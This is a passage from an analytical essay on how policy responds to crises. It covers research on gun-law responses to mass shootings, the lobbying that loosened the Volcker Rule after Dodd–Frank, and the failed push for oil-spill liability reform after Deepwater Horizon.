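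Two other studies found very little change in views on gun policy. *Critical Events and Attitude Change* (Rogowski and Tucker, 2018) followed the same adults before and after Sandy Hook and found neither a shift toward gun control nor polarisation. *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) used nearly 500,000 interviews from July 2019 to January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. The shootings had no appreciable effect on views about gun policy, either nearby or nationally. After two very deadly shootings on consecutive days, people across the country ranked gun policy as more important, but the policies they wanted did not change.

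Baxter-King's evidence is probably the best available, because weekly surveys measured opinion just before and after each shooting, whereas earlier researchers had to compare interviews years apart. It covers only 18 months, and people who had already seen decades of such news may have learned little from more of it. Still, if shootings barely change opinion, a shift among Republican voters is unlikely to explain the looser laws. Dolan (2026), in *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion*, describes new research in which changing how politicians talked about shootings also had little effect on views of gun control.

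### Whether legislators change their votes

Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings*, studied the same question in state legislators. They scored 14,585 legislators on their votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022, using a gun-control group's judgement of whether each bill strengthened or weakened gun laws. They then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with those who never did.

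The average change was close to zero. It was 0.02 on a scale where the typical spread between legislators (one standard deviation) is 0.73. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of that spread. The researchers found no significant change among Democrats or Republicans, after school shootings, or after shootings that killed nine or more people. Affected districts also did not go on to elect legislators with different views on guns.

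Sandy Hook is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. John McKinney, the Republican leader of the Connecticut Senate, represented Newtown and helped negotiate the strict gun law that the state passed in 2013. His voting changed, but the researchers found shifts as large among legislators with no shooting in their district. They estimate that most of his shift came in 2012, and the shooting did not happen until mid-December of that year. Voting scores are a crude measure of a politician's role, however, and a party leader who brings colleagues into negotiations may matter more than his own votes suggest.

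The researchers also interviewed five California legislators who had experienced a shooting in their district. One, a Republican, claimed that the party had threatened to make its help at the next election conditional on not speaking about gun control, which would cost "$1,000,000 per Tweet". The researchers could not confirm the threat, but they found that this legislator posted nothing about gun policy for 181 days after the shooting.

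This study and the finding that Republican legislatures pass more loosening laws can both be right if a shooting changes which bills come to a vote but not how legislators vote. A Republican who has always favoured arming teachers can support a bill to do so without changing position when party leaders make it a priority. Chen and Kappelman's method would also miss a shift that affected all legislators equally, because it compares those whose districts had a shooting with those whose districts did not.

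### Florida after Parkland

Republicans held Florida's governorship and both legislative chambers at the time of the Parkland shooting on February 14, 2018. Three weeks later they passed a law tightening gun control. The Senate approved it 20 to 18 and the House 67 to 50, according to Education Week (2018), after relatives of all 17 victims wrote to lawmakers asking them to pass it. Governor Rick Scott signed it despite the NRA's opposition.

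Truthdig's *Three Weeks After Parkland, Florida Backs Gun Restrictions* reports that the law raised the minimum age for buying rifles and other long guns from 18 to 21, imposed a three-day wait for most purchases of them, and banned bump stocks, which make semi-automatic weapons fire faster. The Parkland gunman was 19 and used a semi-automatic rifle, so the age limit, unlike Manchin–Toomey, addressed a feature of the massacre that prompted it. But the law also let sheriffs train and arm school employees who volunteered. Combining gun restrictions with armed staff may be why it passed, though narrowly. The 2019 law then extended the arming provision to classroom teachers.

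Parkland fits the footnote about shootings with ten or more deaths. Timing probably helped too, because Florida's legislature was in session, with the victims' families watching. Many shootings happen when a state's legislature is out of session, and lawmakers may not return for months.

The age limit has survived repeated attempts to undo it. The Florida House voted to lower the age back to 18 in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (CBS News), and again in January 2026, by 74 votes to 37 (*Bill To Return Gun Purchase Rights to Adults Under 21 Stalls*, 2026, on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms). Each time the bill died in the state Senate. In 2025 the Republican chair of the Senate's Rules Committee, Kathleen Passidomo, refused to take it up, saying she was "not going to replace Parkland" and "I was there" (Orlando Weekly). A gunman had killed two people at Florida State University days earlier, but she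 had made the decision before that attack, according to WJXT's *'Not going to replace Parkland'* (2025). The 2026 bill died in the same committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *HB 133*, 2025).

Veto points therefore make a regulation hard to repeal as well as hard to pass. That protection can be weak, as in Florida, where the age limit depended for at least two years largely on a committee chair who remembered the shooting.

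### State laws since 2014

The finding that loosening laws doubled covers a period that ended in 2014, and gun-control groups have grown since. UCLA Anderson Review, citing figures from the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, reports that more than a dozen states passed 179 gun-control measures in roughly the three years after Parkland. Some of those states had Republican governors. In 2020, states passed 42 laws tightening gun control and 14 loosening it. These counts come from an advocacy group and, again, don't measure how much each law mattered.

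In Virginia, the response to a mass shooting depended largely on which party held the legislative majority. In May 2019 a gunman killed 12 people in a municipal building in Virginia Beach. The Democratic governor called a special session on gun control, and the Republican majority ended it after about 90 minutes. Democrats won both chambers that November, and in 2020 they passed the same proposals for background checks on all gun sales and a red-flag law.

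Republican-controlled states have kept loosening their gun laws, whether or not they have had a recent mass shooting. By 2024, 29 states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, up from a handful ten years earlier. Florida joined them in 2023 but kept its higher minimum age for buying a rifle.

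## How the Volcker Rule was weakened after the 2008 financial crisis

Unlike the background-check bill, the large law responding to the 2008 financial crisis passed Congress. The fight over how much banks would have to change then moved to the agencies that wrote the detailed rules.

### The Dodd–Frank Act

In 2007 and 2008, American financial firms lost heavily on mortgage-related assets. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the insurer AIG survived only because the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. On July 21, 2010, President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, which created a consumer finance regulator, pushed much of derivatives trading into clearing houses, and put the largest financial firms under closer supervision.

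The Act specified what agencies should regulate but often left them to decide how. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec reports in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) that 148 of its provisions required agencies to write rules and another 182 allowed them to. By another count, the Act required 398 rules, and Common Dreams (2013), a left-leaning news site, reported that agencies had written only 38 percent of them nearly three years after the signing. Agencies never finished a few of the rules. They proposed one on bankers' pay in 2011 but still had not finalized it more than a decade later, according to *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024).

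The best-documented of these rules is the Volcker Rule, which comes from section 619 of the Act and is named after Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who proposed it.

### What the rule was for

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell $50 million of a company's bonds. A bank buys them, sells them to other customers over the next few days, and earns the small gap between the two prices. This is market-making, and it lets investors trade without waiting for someone who wants the opposite deal. If the bank buys the same bonds because it expects their price to rise, that is proprietary trading, or trading for its own profit. The two purchases can look identical at the time because they differ mainly in the trader's intent.

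Because the government insures bank deposits and had just rescued several large firms, a bank that bets with its own money can keep its winnings and leave the public with part of a very large loss. Section 619 bans proprietary trading by insured banks and the companies that own them. It also restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. CLMR's *Gaming the System* explains that this is partly because a bank might otherwise be tempted to bail out investors in a troubled fund.

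The rule's connection to the crisis was disputed from the start. Krawiec notes that separate proprietary trading desks had brought in only about 3 percent of banks' revenue, and that several economists thought the crisis would have happened anyway. Obama's advisers considered the rule unworkable. Its defenders could answer that it addressed the incentive behind the rescues, which was to make private bets with a public guarantee, rather than one kind of bad mortgage. Even so, a strict Volcker Rule would have only partly met the standard of addressing the cause of the harm.

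### Concessions in the Senate

The Obama administration came to support the rule for political reasons. Volcker's proposal had appeared in January 2009, in a report by a group of finance professionals and academics, but the administration left it out of its first reform plan. Public anger grew as rescued firms paid large bonuses. On January 19, 2010, Republican Scott Brown won a Massachusetts Senate seat that Democrats had held for decades. Two days later, Obama announced his support for the rule with Volcker beside him.

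Brown's victory also helped to weaken the Volcker Rule. The Democrats no longer had 60 senators, so they needed a few Republican votes for cloture, and Brown reportedly wanted an exemption that suited financial firms in his state in return for his vote. The Senate bill of April 2010 had banned banks from investing in hedge funds and private equity funds. The final Act let a bank put up to 3 percent of its core capital into them, which the press described as a concession to State Street, a Boston bank. Economic ties of this kind mattered more after Deepwater Horizon.

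Senators also rejected a simpler measure that would have left much less for the agencies to decide. The Brown–Kaufman amendment (named after Sherrod Brown of Ohio, not Scott Brown) would have capped each bank's size by limiting its debts to 2 percent of GDP. It lost by 33 votes to 61 in May 2010, with 27 Democrats against. The amendment lacked even a simple majority, so the 60-vote threshold does not explain its defeat.

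### How the wording changed

Two provisions show how the rule loosened.

| Stage | Market-making | Investments in hedge and private equity funds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute, 2010 | Allows it within customers' "reasonably expected near term demands" | Allows up to 3% of any one fund after its first year, and 3% of the bank's core capital in total |
| Draft rule, 2011 | Adds an appendix of tests to separate it from proprietary trading | Keeps the limits and applies them to a wide range of funds |
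| Final rule, 2013 | Drops the appendix; banks must base their holdings on an analysis of customer demand | Keeps the limits but leaves out more kinds of fund |
| Amendments, 2019 and 2020 | Presume that a bank complies if it stays within risk limits that it sets itself | Free credit funds, venture capital funds and some others from the limits |

Appendix B of the 2011 draft listed measures that examiners could use to infer a trader's purpose, including how much a trading desk earned relative to the risk it took, whether the money came from customers' fees or from price changes, and how much of its trading was with customers. If a desk's figures looked suspicious, the bank would have had to convince its regulators that it was not speculating.

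Banks objected to this burden of proof. In *Lobbying with Lawyers*, Libgober and Carpenter (2018) compared the draft rule, the banks' letters and the final rule. Goldman Sachs asked for a rule without "negative presumptions", and Morgan Stanley used a section heading in its letter to ask the agencies to delete Appendix B. The agencies deleted it, which the law firm Morgan Lewis told clients was a significant accommodation to the industry.

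The agencies may also have had good reasons. A bank that makes a market in rarely traded bonds has to hold some for weeks, so its profits depend on price changes even if it never meant to speculate. Strict tests could have discouraged trades that customers wanted. Reformers disliked the draft too. The consumer group Public Citizen (2011) complained that the 298-page draft drew too few clear lines between what banks could and could not do.

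The final rule was tougher than the draft in at least one respect. In 2012, while regulators were still writing the rule, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges, meaning trades that offset other risks. After this second, smaller focusing event, the regulators required a hedge to offset specific, identifiable risks, so a bank could no longer justify a large bet as protection for its business in general.

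### Who met the agencies and who wrote to them

Agencies do not normally have to disclose whom they meet before they publish a draft rule, but they chose to after Dodd–Frank. Krawiec used their logs to count meetings about the Volcker Rule between July 2010 and October 2011. Financial firms, their trade groups and their law firms accounted for 93.1 percent of them. JPMorgan Chase alone attended 27 meetings, Goldman Sachs 22 and Morgan Stanley 19. Public-interest groups, unions, the rule's two Senate sponsors and Volcker attended 31 in total.

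Banks and public-interest groups also had different kinds of meetings with regulators. In March 2011, Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, met the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and two of her senior staff with no other firm present. Public-interest groups mostly met regulators together, and all of those that saw the derivatives regulator about the rule did so in a single meeting.

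Before the agencies began drafting the rule, an oversight council asked for views and received about 8,000 letters, 91 percent of which were versions of one form letter organised by three campaign groups. The other letters from private individuals averaged 86 words, and one consisted only of the word "regulate". The main securities trade association sent 19,500 words. The public's letters expressed anger at the banks but gave officials almost no help in deciding details such as how many days a market-maker may hold a bond.

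Krawiec and Liu, in *The Volcker Rule* (2015), extended the counts to December 2013.

| | Before the draft (July 2010 to October 2011) | After the draft (October 2011 to December 2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with agencies | 448 | 947 |
| Meetings with public-interest groups | 19 (4%) | 108 (11%) |
| Letters received | About 8,000 | 18,450 |
| Letters that were not form letters | About 600 | 381 |

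More people wrote in 2012 than in 2010, and campaigners got a larger share of the meetings, which does not quite fit the idea that the public simply lost interest. But 98 percent of the 2012 letters were form letters. The other letters most often raised the market-making exemption, an issue that required detailed knowledge of how trading desks work.

Krawiec found that hedge funds mostly asked for a narrow rule, because banks invested in them. They also had a reason to want a strict ban, because they compete with banks' trading desks, and pushing for one might have given officials another view to consider. Large investors such as pension funds, which the rule might have protected from conflicts of interest, hardly took part. According to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2012), American banks pushed regulators to apply the restrictions more widely to foreign firms, then encouraged foreign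 governments to complain about the rule's reach.

Official lobbying records miss most of this activity. In *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, Libgober and Carpenter identified 6,155 people who attended 905 Federal Reserve meetings about Dodd–Frank between 2010 and 2018. By comparison, 4,516 registered lobbyists reported working on the whole Act. Only 953 of the 6,155 attendees had registered, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Federal law does not count comment letters and much other work before agencies as lobbying. Rodgin Cohen of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell appeared in the Federal Reserve's logs more often than any other private individual but had not registered as a lobbyist for years.

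Estimates of how much banks spend on regulatory advocacy are rough. The highest estimate in *Unreported regulatory lobbying could be worth up to nearly half a billion dollars annually* (Rojas Egoavil, Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) is $458 million a year for five large bank groups, more than 20 times the lobbying spending they reported.

### Whether the lobbying worked

The number of meetings is evidence of access to officials, but it doesn't establish who changed the rule. Banks may have met officials often and achieved little, or the officials may already have agreed with them.

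Libgober and Carpenter (2018) looked for an answer in share prices. A mild rule is worth money to a bank, so its shares should rise when the Federal Reserve publishes a milder one than investors expected. For each bank, they took the price change in the minutes after an announcement, adjusted it for the market's movement, and ranked it against changes at the same time of day on up to 200 earlier trading days. If the rule did not affect a bank, its price change should rank at the 50th percentile on average.

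Banks that had commented on a rule ranked between the 55th and 62nd percentiles, which would be worth $3.2 billion to about $7 billion to them across all the rules studied. After the final Volcker Rule came out, firms whose letters the agencies had cited in the market-making section ranked at the 64th percentile. Goldman Sachs did better in the hour after the 2011 draft than at the same time on any of the comparison days.

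A Dodd–Frank rule on debit cards is a simpler example, because the main dispute was over the size of a cap on the fee merchants pay for each purchase. In December 2010 the Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents, and card companies' shares fell 7 percent. After receiving many comments, the Fed settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage of the purchase, and the shares rose 5 percent.

Comment letters may not be the reason a final rule is milder than the draft, because regulators may propose something harsher than they want so that they can be seen to compromise. Firms that comment also differ from firms that do not. A later paper, *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020), compared each firm with its most similar competitor, and the advantage of commenting disappeared. Firms that had met the Federal Reserve before the draft still did better than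 similar firms that had not. Libgober calls it plausible, but more speculative, that the meetings caused the gains.

The evidence of influence is therefore stronger for private meetings than for public letters. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), a review for the International Monetary Fund, also found the wider evidence consistent with regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The deletion of Appendix B is the clearest evidence that banks asked for a particular change to the Volcker Rule and got it.

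### Why the banks stayed

Each large bank had much more at stake than any household did. Suppose a looser definition of market-making is worth $300 million a year to one large bank and costs each of 130 million households $5 a year by slightly raising the risk of another crisis. The public loses $650 million a year, more than twice what the bank gains. In 2011 a law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter on the rule. Such a letter pays for itself within a year if it raises the bank's chance of success by one in 3,000. No household would spend an hour writing a letter to save $5, especially as the letter would almost certainly make no difference.

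These numbers are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on their exact size. It resembles the problem of the intense minority in gun politics, but this minority depends much less on voters than on people who can read a draft rule, and it can pay those people for as long as the work lasts.

The threat of a lawsuit also helps the banks' lawyers. In July 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a rule on shareholders' voting rights because the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly assessed its economic effects. After that, officials drafting financial rules had good reason to take a bank's detailed objections seriously, even when they were unpersuasive.

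Banks also had reason to spend money on delaying the rule. Libgober points out that a bank can keep earning money from a practice until the ban takes effect, and by then a friendlier Congress may have changed the law. Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against Dodd–Frank, won the House less than four months after Obama signed it. Some warned regulators against writing a strict Volcker Rule, and the budgets of two of the agencies that had to write it became part of the dispute.

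Banks originally had until July 2014 to comply. The Federal Reserve gave them another year, and later gave them until July 2017 to sell or restructure their older fund investments. The statute allowed up to five more years for holdings that were hard to sell, so banks could keep some until 2022, twelve years after the Act. Regulators defended the delays as a way to avoid forced sales. Volcker replied that leading investment bankers apparently could not reorganise their own business in five years, and wondered whether they expected to get the law changed by 2017.

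### The amendments of 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule. Very few of these banks had done much proprietary trading, but before the change they still had to check that they complied. The exemption probably removed costs without adding much risk.

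Regulators, most of them appointed by President Trump, made the amendments for large banks. The 2013 rule had presumed that a position a bank held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show otherwise. The 2019 version dropped that presumption and instead presumed that positions held for 60 days or more were not proprietary. It also presumed that a market-making desk was serving customers if it kept within the bank's own risk limits. Supervisors could still challenge those limits, but they now had to make the case, which was nearly the reverse of what Appendix B had proposed.

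In 2020 the regulators exempted several kinds of fund from the 3 percent limits, including credit funds, which mainly make loans or buy debt. Goldman Sachs had asked for this exemption in its February 2012 letter, which Libgober quotes. The request failed in 2013, but different officials adopted the exemption seven years later. This does not prove that Goldman's lobbying caused the change, but a firm with enough money to keep lobbying can repeat an unsuccessful request when new officials take over.

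Views of these changes depend partly on how useful people think the original rule was. AFR Education Fund (2018), part of a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called the 2013 version already compromised and argued that the proposed amendments could make it ineffective. Press and Berlau (2018), writing for a free-market think tank, argued in *The Case against the Volcker Rule* that the rule made it harder for small businesses to raise money. The regulators argued more narrowly for exempting credit funds, saying that a bank may make the same loans directly, so lending through a fund adds no new kind of risk.

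The basic ban on proprietary trading has survived. Large banks closed their separate proprietary trading desks around 2010 and 2011 and have not openly reopened them. But the means of detecting proprietary trading on market-making desks have weakened, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it goes on there.

### Mid-sized banks and Silicon Valley Bank

Another part of the 2018 Act had more serious consequences. Dodd–Frank had imposed stricter standards on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including regular stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The new law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened the requirements for most of them. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, was among the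 banks that had lobbied for a higher threshold, and its chief executive had made the case to a Senate committee in 2015.

The Act passed the Senate with 67 votes, 17 of them from the Democratic caucus. Many of those 17 senators wanted to help smaller local banks, and the same bill also eased rules for larger ones. Ten years after the crisis, few voters were likely to punish them for supporting it.

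Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, to stop the panic from spreading.

The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first and its supervisors second. Supervisors had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and to force it to fix them. The review also concluded that the looser rules and a policy change that encouraged gentler supervision had made the supervisors' job harder. Under the older liquidity requirement, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. Its first stress test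 under the new rules was not due until 2024.

The older rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The stress tests then in use were based on interest rates falling in a crisis, so they would probably have missed the danger. Government bonds also count as easily sold assets even after they have lost value. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, favoured stricter regulation, and critics argued that he gave the 2018 changes too much of the blame. Still, the review is direct evidence that undoing a post-crisis rule did harm, and no one has produced similar evidence for the changes to the Volcker Rule.

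### Bank capital since 2023

Silicon Valley Bank's failure was a focusing event, and within months it led regulators to propose new rules. Their July 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. Capital is funding from a bank's owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators had been working on most of the plan before the failure, so they had a proposal ready when the policy window opened. Banks fought it with television advertisements as well as comment letters. In September 2024 Barr outlined a version that would raise the requirement for the largest banks by about 9 percent, but the agencies had adopted neither version when the administration changed in January 2025.

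Regulators then loosened the leverage requirement for the largest banking groups, which makes them hold capital against all their assets, however safe. The change was adopted in November 2025 and took effect in April 2026. It cut the minimum capital for the groups' main banking subsidiaries by more than a quarter, but for each group as a whole by less than 2 percent on average, because other requirements still applied. Supporters said the old version had discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds. Critics feared that subsidiaries with less capital would be more likely to fail in a crisis.

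The capital rules are nonetheless the best evidence against the view that banks escaped reform. In early 2009, large American banks held common equity, the most reliable form of capital, equal to about 5.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. By 2016 the figure was above 12 percent, and they have kept most of that increase. They came through the 2020 pandemic without a major failure, although huge government support for the economy makes that a weak test.

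One likely reason for the difference is that capital is easier to measure than a trader's intentions. Banks have argued for lower capital requirements, but anyone can see when a regulator lowers them. Higher capital also protects against losses of any kind, including the mortgage losses that caused the 2008 crisis, so the capital requirements came closer to decisive regulation than the Volcker Rule did.

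## Deepwater Horizon and the regulation of an industry that regions depend on

On April 20, 2010, an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP about 50 miles off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to hold back oil and gas, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed too. Oil flowed for 87 days. Government scientists estimated that 4.9 million barrels left the well, and a federal judge later found that about 3.2 million reached the sea. By either estimate, it was the largest marine oil spill in US history.

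Congress passed a new banking statute after the financial crisis but never passed one on drilling safety after Deepwater Horizon. One explanation is that much of the Gulf coast depended on the industry that had polluted it.

### The House bill and the liability cap

On July 30, 2010, the House voted 209 to 193 for the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources Act, or CLEAR Act. According to *The CLEAR Act*, a summary on the House Speaker's website, the bill would have required independent certification of critical equipment, broken up the agency that oversaw drilling, and removed a $75 million cap on what oil companies owe for economic damage. It would also have given subpoena power to the presidential commission investigating the spill. The House had already passed a separate bill granting that power in June, but the Senate never passed it.

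Even the House made a concession to the Gulf. The campaign group Environment Texas complained that members had added an amendment by Charlie Melancon of Louisiana and Travis Childers of Mississippi, both Democrats, to let deepwater drilling resume before the government's six-month suspension ended.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set the liability cap. A company responsible for an offshore spill had to pay for the whole clean-up, but it owed at most $75 million for economic losses, such as those of fishermen and hotels. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety rule. A federal trust fund could cover some of the losses above the cap, up to $1 billion per spill.

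The $75 million liability cap weakens a company's incentive to prevent a spill. Suppose a well has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout that would cost other businesses $5 billion. The expected damage is $5 million, but the company's expected liability is only $75,000, or 1.5 percent of that.

Removing the cap would only partly fix this. A company with $500 million in assets would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the damage, so its expected cost would still be only $500,000. The law would also have to require companies to show in advance, usually with insurance, that they could pay. The CLEAR Act would have tightened that requirement too, and smaller producers objected to it because they might not find an insurer.

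### Why the Senate never voted

In May, Senator Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, had tried to raise the cap to $10 billion. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, objected. The Los Angeles Times' *Republican senator blocks higher liability cap on oil spills* (2010) describes a later objection by James Inhofe of Oklahoma, and Roll Call's *Republicans Block Proposals to Raise Cap on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reports another from him a week after that.

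Both senators said they were protecting small companies. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Murkowski argued that firms smaller than the oil majors would be unable to get financing or insurance. Inhofe cited figures showing that independent producers accounted for 63 percent of the Gulf's natural gas and 36 percent of its oil, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate panel plans hearing on offshore spill liability limits*. Menendez replied that some of these independents were $40 billion companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010).

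Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, introduced a broader bill on July 28. It would have removed the cap and paid for natural gas vehicles, electric vehicles and home energy improvements. On August 3 he shelved it, and Salon's *Senate Democrats delay vote on spill, energy bill* (2010) reported that Democratic leaders lacked the 60 votes they needed. Reid promised to try again in the fall, but the Senate never voted on his bill or the House's.

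Reid blamed the Republicans, but two Democrats from oil-producing states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, also opposed unlimited liability. According to the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), a policy group, they wanted to raise the cap rather than remove it. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, so without those two Reid needed three Republicans to reach 60 votes, and he had none.

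Murkowski and other Republicans accepted that the liability limit needed to rise after 20 years, so most senators could in principle have agreed to raise it from $75 million without removing it. Some rejected the highest figures because they feared driving small producers out of the Gulf, but that fear doesn't explain why senators failed to agree on a lower figure.

### How an industry can win without lobbying

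The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained this kind of fear in general terms in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". As Farrelly (2007) summarises it in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, a government can forbid companies to do things, but it cannot compel them to invest or hire, so it has to induce them to. A reform that makes business less profitable therefore tends to cause unemployment or weaken the economy.

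According to the theory of economic centrality, the more a place depends on an industry, the more its politicians stand to lose by restricting it. Offshore drilling shows how this might work. A strict safety rule raises the cost of a well, so companies drill fewer. Rig workers lose wages, the boatyards and caterers that serve the rigs lose customers, and the state collects less tax. If enough oil stays in the ground, fuel prices may rise too. Voters who suffer these losses are likely to blame whoever passed the rule, so a legislator who foresees this has a reason to drop the proposal before any oil company asks.

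The theory does not require corruption. A senator who protects drilling jobs may be doing what most constituents want, and may be right to do so if a rule would cost more than the damage it prevents.

In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke call this structural power because it comes from a company's role in the economy. They distinguish it from instrumental power, which comes from other resources, such as lobbyists, donations and friends in office. They add that either kind can work automatically or be used deliberately. The table applies their distinction to oil.

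| | Without any action by companies | Through deliberate action |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | A senator expects a rule to cost jobs and drops it | A company rejects the government's terms because it can earn enough elsewhere |
| Instrumental power | An official goes easy on companies that might later offer a job | Companies lobby and donate to campaigns |

Their own evidence comes from the bank rescues of 2008. American banks had far more lobbying power than British ones, yet the American government got a better deal for taxpayers. One large British bank earned most of its revenue abroad and could refuse its government's preferred plan, while the big American banks depended on the American market and could not risk defying its regulators.

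The dependence is mutual, as *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) argues of states and large firms in general. An oil company can move a rig to Brazil but not its Gulf leases, so it will accept a costly rule if those leases are valuable enough. In 2010 the government ran something close to an experiment on how much investment a restriction would drive away.

### The drilling moratorium

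On May 28, 2010, the Interior Department suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Wells already producing oil could continue. Companies that supplied the rigs sued, and on June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the suspension, finding that the government had not justified such a sweeping measure. An appeals court refused to put the judge's order on hold, partly because there was no sign that drilling was about to resume. On July 12 the department issued a second suspension, which defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of by water depth. The department lifted it on October 12, seven weeks early.

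Forecasts of the moratorium's economic damage varied widely. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, predicted about 8,000 lost jobs on the Gulf coast in the Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). State and local governments would also lose tax revenue, including $59.3 million in Louisiana, according to a trade-magazine article that the House Natural Resources Committee (2010) circulated. In September Mason more than doubled his job forecast, and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, publicised the new figure in *New Study* (2010). Five days earlier, federal agencies had published a much lower estimate in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010).

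| Source | Date in 2010 | Jobs lost on the Gulf coast |
|---|---|---|
| Mason, first forecast | July | About 8,000 |
| Interior Department, preliminary | July | 23,000 |
| Federal agencies, joint report | September 16 | 8,000 to 12,000, temporarily |
| Mason, second forecast | September 21 | 19,536 |

The two September estimates are closer than they seem. The agencies calculated that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over the six months. Using a standard multiplier, which adds the jobs lost when suppliers and workers cut their own spending, they converted this into nearly 20,000 lost jobs, almost exactly Mason's number. They then assumed the true effect would be 40 to 60 percent as large, because most companies were keeping their crews. The blog post *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* objected that most of the good news came from this assumption.

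That criticism is fair, but other evidence in the agencies' report supports the same conclusion. Average employment among rig workers fell by about 2,000. Nearly all the deepwater rigs stayed in the Gulf. By mid-September, only 820 people in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had linked their continuing unemployment claims to the moratorium, out of more than 300,000 claims. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on deepwater drilling, employment rose by 0.7 percent between April and July, about the same as nationally.

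These figures understate the harm to some people. The count leaves out self-employed workers because they could not claim unemployment benefits. WBUR's *Feds* (2010) noted that clean-up work and BP's spending also hid some of the losses. A welder who lost work on the rigs did not necessarily get a job collecting oil. But some of the losses would have happened even without a moratorium, because the blowout itself would have slowed drilling.

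In a 2014 study, the economist Joseph Aldy compared employment in coastal and inland counties before and after the spill. Louisiana's oil-producing parishes gained jobs on balance, while parts of Florida's Gulf coast lost them. Aldy had advised the Obama White House on energy, but he used employment records that anyone can check. The study measures the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium, so it does not isolate the effect of the moratorium.

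The forecasts of lost oil production, by contrast, were too low. The agencies expected the moratorium to reduce Gulf output by 82,000 barrels a day in 2011, roughly 0.1 percent of world production and too little to affect prices. Output fell by about 235,000 barrels a day. Older wells were declining, and regulators were slow to approve new ones after the moratorium ended, issuing the first new deepwater permit only in February 2011. Even this larger drop was under 0.3 percent of world production, so the fear of higher fuel prices had little basis.

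### Louisiana and Florida

In Louisiana, the state that the spill had hit hardest, politicians of both parties acted on the frightening forecasts. In July about 11,000 people protested against the moratorium at an arena in Lafayette, where the Republican governor, Bobby Jindal, spoke. Landrieu, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's small business committee, which held three hearings on the moratorium's effect on the Gulf economy, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the third, *Senate Hearing 111-1172*. She also blocked Obama's nominee for budget director over the moratorium for about two months, until drilling permits began to move again.

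This is what the theory predicts, and it happened because of what people expected. The actual job losses were fairly small, but few people knew that in July. The Institute for Energy Research, which has taken oil-industry money, and the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, also encouraged the expectation. Companies with instrumental power can use it to make their structural power look larger, which makes the two hard to separate in practice. The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, whom Culpepper and Reinke quote, had argued that the threat of lost investment can shape a government's agenda but not determine what it does, and that lobbying settles the details.

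Florida is a useful comparison because it shares the Gulf with Louisiana and has Republican leaders who are usually friendly to oil, but its coastal economy depends on tourism and it has almost no offshore production. Under a 2006 law, Louisiana, Texas, Mississippi and Alabama receive a share of federal revenue from Gulf leases, but Florida does not.

Many of Florida's voters and politicians, by contrast, have opposed drilling off their coast. In 2018, 69 percent of voters approved a constitutional ban on drilling in state waters, though the same measure also banned vaping in indoor workplaces. In 2020 President Trump, who favoured more drilling almost everywhere else, extended a ban on new federal leases near Florida until 2032. When his second administration proposed in November 2025 to sell leases in part of the eastern Gulf, Florida Republicans including Governor Ron DeSantis and Senator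 Rick Scott objected.

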